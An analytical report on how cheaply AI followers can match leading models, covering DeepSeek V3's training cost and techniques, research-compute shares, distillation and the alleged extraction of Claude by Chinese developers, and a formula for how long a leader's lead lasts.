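DeepSeek describes multi-head latent attention as a way to make the model cheaper to run, though commentators often list it among the reasons for the low training cost. While generating text, a model keeps a set of numbers in memory for every earlier token. V3 compresses these to 576 numbers per token in each layer, while standard attention with the same dimensions would need 32,768.

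Much of this was already public:

| Technique | Public before V3 | New in V3 | Mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes, including DeepSeek's own design with many small experts | Balancing mainly by bonus, an idea from a paper earlier in 2024 | Training FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction | Yes, in a slightly different form | Predicting the extra token in sequence rather than in parallel | FLOP needed for a given score |
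| 8-bit arithmetic | Yes, with few results from large models | Scaling in small groups, shown to work on a very large model | Chip-hours |
| Engineering around slow links | Earlier scheduling methods | DualPipe and custom communication code | Chip-hours |
| Multi-head latent attention | Yes, in DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Nothing essential | Memory when running the model |

"New" here means new to the public. Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had been training in 8-bit arithmetic for some time. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in his Interconnects newsletter post *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that only three to five other laboratories had done many of these things well.

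None of the listed techniques required access to a leader's model. To the extent that they explain the low cost, V3 is mainly an example of the general saving, which was available to any developer training at the end of 2024. But a developer with far fewer chips might have gained less from these techniques. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. His evidence for V3 comes from the literature, since his team's own experiments used a 165-million-parameter model and did not include a full mixture of experts.

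### Two baselines, two rates

The reduction from Llama to V3 becomes a yearly rate when raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between the models. The same calculation works for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute, but outsiders estimate it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Baseline | Training FLOP | Months before V3 | Reduction | Implied fall per year |
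|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 11× | about 320× |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 21 | 6× | 2.8× |

(Llama's compute often appears as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would give about 360× a year.)

A single follower's compute figure can therefore give a rate of under 3× a year or over 300× a year. Both calculations are correct, but neither is a good estimate of how fast the compute requirement was falling.

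Llama is a poor baseline because, as Shah said when he objected to its place in Scher's data, Meta used an unusual amount of compute for the capability it got. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released about three months before V3, took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher's estimate, only about two and a half times V3's total. V3 scored well above Qwen2.5 in DeepSeek's own tests, so the compute ratio leaves out some of the improvement. But compute still fell by much less than a factor of eleven from the best earlier open model to V3.

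The short interval also magnifies any error. If Llama had needed half as much compute, the implied rate would drop from 320× to about 60×. Halving the GPT-4 compute figure would only lower the rate implied by GPT-4 from 2.8× to 1.9×.

The longer interval makes GPT-4 the steadier baseline, but V3 is considerably more capable than the original GPT-4. A developer in December 2024 could have matched GPT-4 with less than V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rate of 2.8× is too low.

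V3 and Llama also differ in capability. Before post-training, V3 scored 64.4 to Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 61.6 to 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama did better on two reading-comprehension tests. V3, trained with an eleventh of the compute, was almost as good as Llama at predicting text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. Of these tests, that one is closest to the measure Ho and colleagues used for 2012 to 2023. DeepSeek ran all of the tests itself.

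The most useful baseline would be the cheapest earlier model with the same capability, released long enough before V3 that a month or two wouldn't change the answer much. The main candidates are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek claimed to match, but neither company has published how much compute it used to train its model. The models' capabilities also differed from V3's. V3 solved 39.2 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 16.0 percent for Claude and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude scored 50.8 percent and V3 scored 42.0 percent.

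### A break with the trend or a point on it

Many people first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors sold technology stocks, according to CTV News, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. A common interpretation was that DeepSeek had departed from the usual economics of AI. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models. Patel and colleagues described a popular belief that DeepSeek was so efficient the world no longer needed more compute.

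At the same $2 per chip-hour, training Llama would have cost $62 million, and Llama was an expensive model for what it could do. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If that is right, V3 cost perhaps a quarter or an eighth as much. People who found much larger ratios were usually comparing DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole spending on AI. A ratio of fifty would mean that a comparable model cost about $280 million.

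Amodei thought V3 was at best on the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about 4× a year, so by January 2025 he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by about a factor of two in training cost. On these estimates, V3 could have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is at or above Sonnet's cost if that was "a few $10M's".

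The result depends slightly on how one counts the months. Amodei measured from Sonnet's training to the date of his essay, but by his own account only seven to ten months separated Sonnet's training from V3's. At a rate of 4× a year, costs would fall by 2.2× to 3.2× over that time. After the same adjustment for quality, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million, which is still a few tens of millions.

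The argument depends on numbers that only Anthropic can check, and Amodei based his claim that Sonnet was better partly on private evaluations. He also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. His 4× figure was a guess. He appears to have meant it to cover hardware and engineering as well as algorithms, so it isn't directly comparable with rates measured in FLOP. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he said he meant a fall relative to models trained six months to a year earlier.

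Still, his reading fits the evidence better than the idea of a break from the trend. If the true catch-up rate is 10× or more, as several estimates in the previous section suggest, V3 was if anything a little expensive for its date. Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing V3 with GPT-4o. V3 beats GPT-4o on many tests, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and they were not surprised that a later model needed less compute. They credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach that combination of cost and capability. Amodei thought the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

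### What DeepSeek spent as a company

Another objection is that the $5.6 million, even if accurate, doesn't measure what V3 cost to create. Lambert called it deceptive to base a model's cost on the market price of the chips used in its final run. Developers normally test ideas on thousands of small models before they risk a big run, and he guessed that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute given in its report. At the same $2 an hour, that adds $11 million to $22 million. His own team fine-tuned about a thousand models while developing the post-training recipe for its Tülu 3 model, and a figure for the final run would count only one of them.

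DeepSeek also had to pay for salaries, electricity and the chips themselves. The V3 report has 139 technical authors. Lambert estimated that a year of operations cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

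These figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates, not DeepSeek's accounts. Amodei also mentioned 50,000 chips, but he took the number from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lambert cited estimates equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 of the older A100 chips.

A figure of $1.6 billion would overstate the cost of V3, just as $5.6 million would understate the cost of running DeepSeek. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading, serving customers, research and training. V3 was trained on 2,048 of them, about 4 percent of the estimated total, in less than two months.

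Company-wide comparisons make DeepSeek look less frugal, though estimates differ on how much. Amodei supposed that DeepSeek's chip stock was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American AI companies. Lambert compared his figure of $500 million a year for DeepSeek with AI spending approaching or passing $10 billion at American technology companies, a ratio of about twenty. Part of the disagreement is over which companies to compare DeepSeek with, since the largest technology companies spent far more at the time than a specialised developer like Anthropic.

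A follower would pay roughly $5.6 million to repeat V3's final run if it already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings. DeepSeek published the finished model and a detailed description of its methods, but not its training data. Lambert expected that in "a few years" others could train a model of V3's quality for about $5.5 million, but that until then they would have to pay far more, partly to hire people who could solve the same problems again. A follower's budget therefore has to cover more than the final run's compute, even when the leader is unusually open about its methods.

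### The later figure for R1

The cost of R1 became public later in 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported it as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to create example answers. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

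R1 starts from V3, so its reported total training cost is $5.9 million, of which the $294,000 reasoning stage makes up 5 percent. Some coverage treated the $294,000 as the whole cost of a leading model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* contrasted it with Amodei's mid-2024 projection that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that the figure leaves out V3, and that outside estimates of V3's full cost ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The R1 figure also excludes trial runs, including experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

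In January 2025, Patel and colleagues suggested that the R1 paper omitted its compute because the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. Amodei guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", and the later disclosure suggests he was right, at least about the final runs. He argued that companies had only just begun to train models to reason, so small sums still bought large improvements and several developers could reach the same level at once. He expected this to end as they all spent more.

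### DeepSeek's models in 2026

V3.1, V3.2 and R1 all used V3's basic design, and The Decoder describes V4 as the company's first new architecture since then. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gives the active parameters and training tokens of two models, Pro and Flash. It gives the same information for a newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September. These numbers allow a rough FLOP count:

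| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 8 or 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2.2 or 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4.1-Flash has two values because it uses 8 billion parameters to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. The higher value is probably closer to the number used in training, because the model has to predict tokens throughout the training text.

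DeepSeek put V3's chip-hours in the abstract of its report. The abstracts and introductions of the two 2026 reports give neither chip-hours nor a dollar cost, so they provide no newer figure to compare directly with V3's $5.6 million. The simple formula has also become a worse guide to the total. Post-training took only 0.2 percent of V3's reported chip-hours. For V4, the formula leaves out the work of training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, partly through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and then distilling them into a single model.

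Even so, the pre-training figures show DeepSeek using better methods in both of the ways described earlier. V4-Flash needed about a quarter less compute than V3, and its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. For V4-Pro, the company used nearly three times as much compute as for V3 and got an even stronger model. V4.1-Flash then roughly matched V4-Pro's base model, also according to DeepSeek, with less than half the pre-training compute if the higher count is right. DeepSeek was matching its own earlier model, so at least this reduction did not depend on another developer having gone first.

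## What a follower saves because another developer went first

Other savings depend on another developer having gone first. Some lower the cost of a follower's final training run, but most lower only the cost of the research before it. FLOP counts and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 both exclude research, so the usual comparisons miss much of what a follower can save.

### Savings on research

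When a leader releases a model, its rivals learn that the model's capabilities are achievable. A developer without that knowledge has to spread its experiments over many ideas, including some that nobody can make work.

Suppose every research problem has five plausible approaches that each take the same amount of compute to test. Half the problems have no solution, and each of the others has exactly one approach that works. A leader that tests the approaches one by one needs three tests on average to solve a solvable problem and spends five on each unsolvable one, so it runs an average of eight tests per success. A follower that works only on problems somebody has already solved needs three tests on average, or one if it also knows which approach worked. The final run takes the same amount of compute in all three cases.

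A follower can learn which approach worked from papers, openly released code, leaks and rumours. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that it can also infer how a developer built a released model from how the model behaves. A method learned this way reduces the compute needed for the final run, but the leader already has the method, so the follower's only advantage is still the research compute it saves.

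Even a well-described method leaves many choices open, such as how much code or mathematics to mix into the training text. The leader settled these through smaller runs, and a follower that obtains the settings can skip most of those runs. It will probably have to repeat a few, because its data and chips are different. It may also repeat some of the leader's failures, since developers seldom publish what didn't work. Skipping these experiments saves research compute but doesn't reduce the compute needed for the final training run.

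People who leave the leader know about its failures too, so a follower can hire them to avoid some experiments, although it then spends money on salaries instead of compute. An experienced engineer may also keep more of the chips busy during the final run, which saves chip-hours but not FLOP. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much compute a new employee saves.

There are no good public figures for bought training environments either. An environment is a set of tasks used for reinforcement learning, together with software that checks whether a model has done them, such as a buggy program and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. A supplier that has designed one for a leader can sell something similar to other developers for less than it would cost them to design their own. This makes preparing for the training run cheaper, but the run itself still takes about as much compute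 because the follower's model has to attempt the tasks, usually many times each.

A follower can also use the leader's model as a research assistant. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude for wider AI research, including reinforcement learning and model architecture. This lowers research costs, but the leader can do the same with its own model and usually gets it earlier, so little of the saving is unique to followers.

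### How much of the compute goes to research

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how three companies divided their spending on research and development compute, a total that includes final runs:

| Company and period | Total R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
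| MiniMax, Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

(Z.ai is the name Zhipu AI uses outside China. The last two columns follow from the others.)

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but they did not say how much of it went on final runs. Denain and Wu worked this out from the training compute of models released about three months after each spending period, to allow for the delay between paying for compute and releasing a model. They converted FLOP into dollars:

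cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, of 15 to 35 percent in pre-training and less in reinforcement learning, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. By this formula, a run the size of V3's, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could cost about $4 million to $19 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to carry this uncertainty into the results.

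MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little to estimate the model's training cost precisely, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is too low, because the calculation removes the video models' final runs but still includes the research for those models in the total.

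For all three companies, the shares measure spending rather than FLOP. A dollar spent on research probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, which keep chips less busy. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only computing services it bought from others, and including the hardware it owned would lower the share for final runs.

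If a follower could skip every experiment and go straight to a copy of the leader's final run, it would pay for only that run. At OpenAI's proportions, its compute bill would be 9.6 percent of the leader's, a saving of slightly more than tenfold. More generally, let *f* be the final run's share of the leader's total and *q* the fraction of the remaining spending that a follower avoids:

follower's cost / leader's cost = 1 − *q*(1 − *f*)

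With *f* at 0.096, a follower that avoids half of the other spending saves 1.8×, and one that avoids nine-tenths saves 5.4×. Getting most of the tenfold saving requires avoiding almost all of that spending, which would be hard in practice. A follower needs its own synthetic data or a substitute, and part of OpenAI's 2024 spending was for later models that a follower would also have to develop to keep up.

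A follower that skipped most of the research should spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. If it started from OpenAI's proportions and halved its other compute spending, that share would rise from 9.6 to about 18 percent. If it cut the other spending by nine-tenths, the share would pass 50 percent. Z.ai's share, 12.3 percent, is close to OpenAI's and doesn't suggest that it skipped research on this scale. MiniMax's 22.6 percent is more consistent with skipping research, and Denain and Wu note that Anthropic had accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. But most of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears when video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

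The ratio is also an indirect test of what a follower saves, because a follower that skips experiments others have already run can spend the money on new ones. Its share for final runs then stays the same, even though it gets more from its budget. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. The figures suggest that neither Z.ai nor MiniMax simply copied a recipe and ran it, but they can't show how many experiments either would have needed if nobody had gone first.

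### Imitation costs in other industries

Economists have measured the same kind of saving for ordinary products. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) compared what it cost to develop 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms with what it cost, or would cost, another firm to imitate them legally. An imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator on average and took about 70 percent as long, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

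That is a saving of about 1.5×, far below the tenfold limit for an AI developer that skips all research. One likely reason is that Mansfield's team included the cost of factories, equipment and starting up production and marketing. An imitator must build its own factory, just as an AI follower must do its own final run. With OpenAI's split between final runs and other compute, an AI follower would reach the same cost ratio of 0.65 by avoiding about 39 percent of the other compute.

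The cost ratio varied widely around the averages, and for about half the products it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than the original innovation, often because the innovator had technical know-how from long experience with related products. Patents don't reveal this know-how, and rivals can't easily get it for some time. Published AI papers may omit just as much, which is a reason to take hiring seriously as a way for followers to get it.

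Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11 percent, though by about 30 percent for prescription drugs. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it had kept secret. An AI developer faces a similar choice between secrecy and disclosure when it decides whether to publish a method.

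Mansfield's team timed each imitator from the start of its own research, so the time ratio does not measure the leader's lead. If a leader takes 24 months and a follower starts only on release day, a ratio of 0.70 means the follower finishes almost 17 months after the leader. If the follower instead starts 12 months after the leader did, it finishes less than five months behind. A lead can therefore be short largely because the two developers worked in parallel.

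The study applies only loosely to AI. It covers products from a different era, and for 14 of the 48, the innovating firm estimated the cost of imitation because no imitator had yet appeared. Still, it gives reason to doubt that followers get research for almost nothing.

### How distillation works

Distillation, unlike the other channels, can make a follower's final run cheaper than the leader's. It usually goes like this:

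1. The developer collects prompts of the kind it wants its model to handle, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It may check the answers and discard bad ones, for instance by running the code.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the stored answers token by token.

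The last step uses the same kind of objective as pre-training. For each answer, training reduces

L = −Σ log *p*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. When a developer distils its own model, it can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens, which contain more information. An outsider usually gets only the text.

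This training takes little compute. If a follower has 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, training a student with 7 billion parameters on them once takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the teacher is as large as V3, with 37 billion active parameters, generating the answers takes roughly another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Together, the two steps take less than one seven-thousandth of V3's training compute. But the student needs pre-training first, which would take about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B. That is over a thousand times as much compute as the distillation.

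When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to an *Economist* article that Hindustan Times republished in October 2026. DeepSeek developed both models, so this is evidence of how well distillation works, not of one company catching up with another.

### Why it saves most on reinforcement learning

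A model learns facts and ordinary writing from text that any large developer can collect, so a follower has little need to get them from a teacher model. Skill at long reasoning is harder to learn from such text because the internet contains few complete records of how people work through hard problems. Developers now train much of this skill through reinforcement learning.

That can take a lot of compute. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It has to generate 10 million tokens, on average, to produce one success. If reinforcement learning eventually makes it succeed half the time, a follower that queries the finished model needs only two attempts on average, or 20,000 tokens, to get a correct solution. The follower also gets more from each success, because a reward normally indicates only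 that the final answer was right, while the follower's model can learn from every token of the finished model's transcript.

According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was built on V3, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers did better than they would have if DeepSeek had applied the same reinforcement learning to them directly. A small model seldom finds good solutions on its own, so it gives reinforcement learning little to reward.

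A follower can potentially save more now that leaders rely more on reinforcement learning. American developers spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to it, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. If reinforcement learning took half the compute of a final run and distillation replaced all of it, the follower's final run would need half as much compute. To save more on that run, the follower would also have to replace some pre-training with the teacher's answers. It would also save on the experiments and environments that the leader needed to make its reinforcement learning work, so the effect on its whole budget could be larger or smaller than twofold.

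How much data a follower needs depends on the task and on the student. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after training on s1K, a curated set of about a thousand worked solutions, with models that DeepSeek had distilled using far more data:

| Student's parameters | MATH, small set | MATH, DeepSeek's set | AIME, small set | AIME, DeepSeek's set |
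|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43% | 82% | 7% | 40% |
| 14 billion | 79% | 90% | 23% | 59% |
| 32 billion | 87% | 91% | 37% | 83% |

The largest student came within about four points of DeepSeek's version on MATH, the easier test, but got less than half its score on the AIME. The AIME scores are noisy because each year's competition has only 30 problems. A large model that already has most of the necessary knowledge may need only a few examples to start applying it to moderately hard problems, but small students and harder problems need much more data.

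Small sets can still be useful. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used only 920 answers from R1, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, and kept the roughly 15 percent that were wrong. As its title states, distillation can outperform reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. But these students were learning a narrow skill, and matching a leading model across programming, research and long tasks with software tools would take far more examples.

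### How much followers distil

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the work. They show distillation spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial use.

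Some of the projects were small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, which they scored and refined before training smaller Qwen models on it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appealed to developers short of compute because they could get repeated use out of one expensive query. Much of this evidence comes from the developers' own documents rather than from an American company's accusations. It shows that the practice is common, but not how much it contributes to China's best models.

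The largest numbers come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes these exchanges with Claude to five Chinese developers:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
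| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 0.4 million |

The total is about 190 million, close to the widely reported figure of more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported a total of over 16 million for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The newer total is more than 200 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its small model. The two aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's count includes exchanges in which Claude cleaned or graded existing data, and a developer may throw away many of the answers it collects.

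Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a large, covert campaign to reproduce a model's capabilities without permission. The training technique is the same as in ordinary distillation. The company says it is highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI.

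On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations, alleging that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also alleged distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run in any case.

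China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. The commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Chinese officials were less absolute in private talks in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

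It is easier to establish that Chinese developers use distillation than that it is the main reason they have caught up. The American official told Reuters that Washington believes it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese developers had found algorithms that make attention, the step in which a model relates pieces of text to one another, about ten times less complex to compute. A developer could save compute this way without distilling another developer's model.

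SCSP, an American think tank, favours stronger protection against distillation, but its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't separate gains from distillation from a developer's own progress. Message counts can't either. A direct test would train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers, then measure how much extra compute the version without them needed to catch up. No Chinese developer has published such a test for a leading model. The available estimates are judgments. For example, Saif Khan, a researcher at a Washington think tank, thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation.

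### Attempts to limit distillation

American developers have tried to make distillation harder, mainly by protecting their models' reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation. A transcript shows the student model how to reach an answer, which may itself be just a single number.

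Anthropic said in October 2026 that it restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage automatic filter to block requests that appear designed to extract that data, and limits or bans repeat offenders. It also charges for some blocked requests. The company said these measures had cut distillers' collection of reasoning data by 90 to 99 percent, and that the filter wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

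According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, both figures are based on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. Anthropic can also count only the collection it detects, so its measured reduction would be too large if distillers found a method it hadn't noticed.

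A reduction of this size would leave followers with some data. If the number of exchanges fell in the same proportion, the five developers would still collect between 2 million and 19 million in five months, more than the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's small model. Anthropic's percentages refer to reasoning data, so the remaining exchanges might be less useful. The developers would also keep the data they already have, although old answers become less valuable as leading models improve. The defences would hurt followers most when they need a lot of recent reasoning on hard tasks, which is also when copying saves the most reinforcement learning.

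Anthropic gives up some business to protect its models. The Hindustan Times article puts the possible loss at 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and some customers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. A developer that sells access to its best model can make copying slower and more expensive, but its customers still need useful answers, and a rival can learn something from those answers.

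## Why cheaper training also helps the leader

Cheaper training lets a follower match an existing model, but the leader uses many of the same efficiency improvements to train its next one. The length of a lead therefore also depends on how fast the leader moves, how much more compute it has, and whether extra compute still brings useful gains.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe both effects with a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, which a developer turns into a model with performance *p*:

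b = H(i) and p = A(b), so p = A(H(i))

H is the price of hardware and A is the efficiency of the methods, and both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This drop in cost is the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better classifier than in 2017.

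Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of developer towards some capability X. To put invented numbers on their example, let X require 500 units of effective compute, and let efficiency improve tenfold in each period:

| Period | Large investor | Company with a moderate budget | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 (reaches X) | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 (reaches X) | 100 |
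| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 (reaches X) |

By the time the company reaches X, the large investor may already have a more advanced capability, Y, as Heim and Pilz point out.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to improvements, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending fastest. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, and Google, Meta and Amazon design their own AI chips. Both departures from the model widen the lead. But followers gain when a leader sells access to its model or releases the parameters, or when someone steals them.

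The lead can also shrink because the task has a performance ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better classifier adds little. A ceiling can also be practical. An app that responds to a fixed list of voice commands doesn't improve when its model learns rarer words. Near a ceiling, the leader gains little from better efficiency, while followers keep catching up. Rapidly diminishing returns to compute have a similar effect.

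A leader with almost no performance advantage left may still keep its customers because switching is costly or because its size lets it charge less. In a zero-sum contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model may also be enough to win most of the reward.

This model is conceptual. Pilz and colleagues did not fit its curves to data, so it can't predict how long a lead will last.

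### A simple formula for the lag

With constant budgets, the lag depends only on the size of the compute gap and the pace of better methods. If both budgets grow, the lag is shorter. Let training compute grow by a factor *g* each year and methods improve by a factor *m*, for both developers. If the follower has equally good methods but *R* times less compute, the lag is the time the leader needs to increase its effective compute *R*-fold:

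(g × m)^lag = R, so lag in years = ln R / ln(g × m)

The following numbers illustrate the formula and are not an estimate of any real lead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at 5× a year since 2020. For methods, 3× a year is the usual pre-training figure. A catch-up rate such as 16× would be the wrong choice here, because it already includes distillation and other savings that only followers get. For *R*, 16 is realistic, since by Epoch AI's estimates OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on final runs as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai, over slightly different periods. The lag is then

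ln 16 / ln 15 = 2.77 / 2.71 ≈ 1.02 years, or about 12 months

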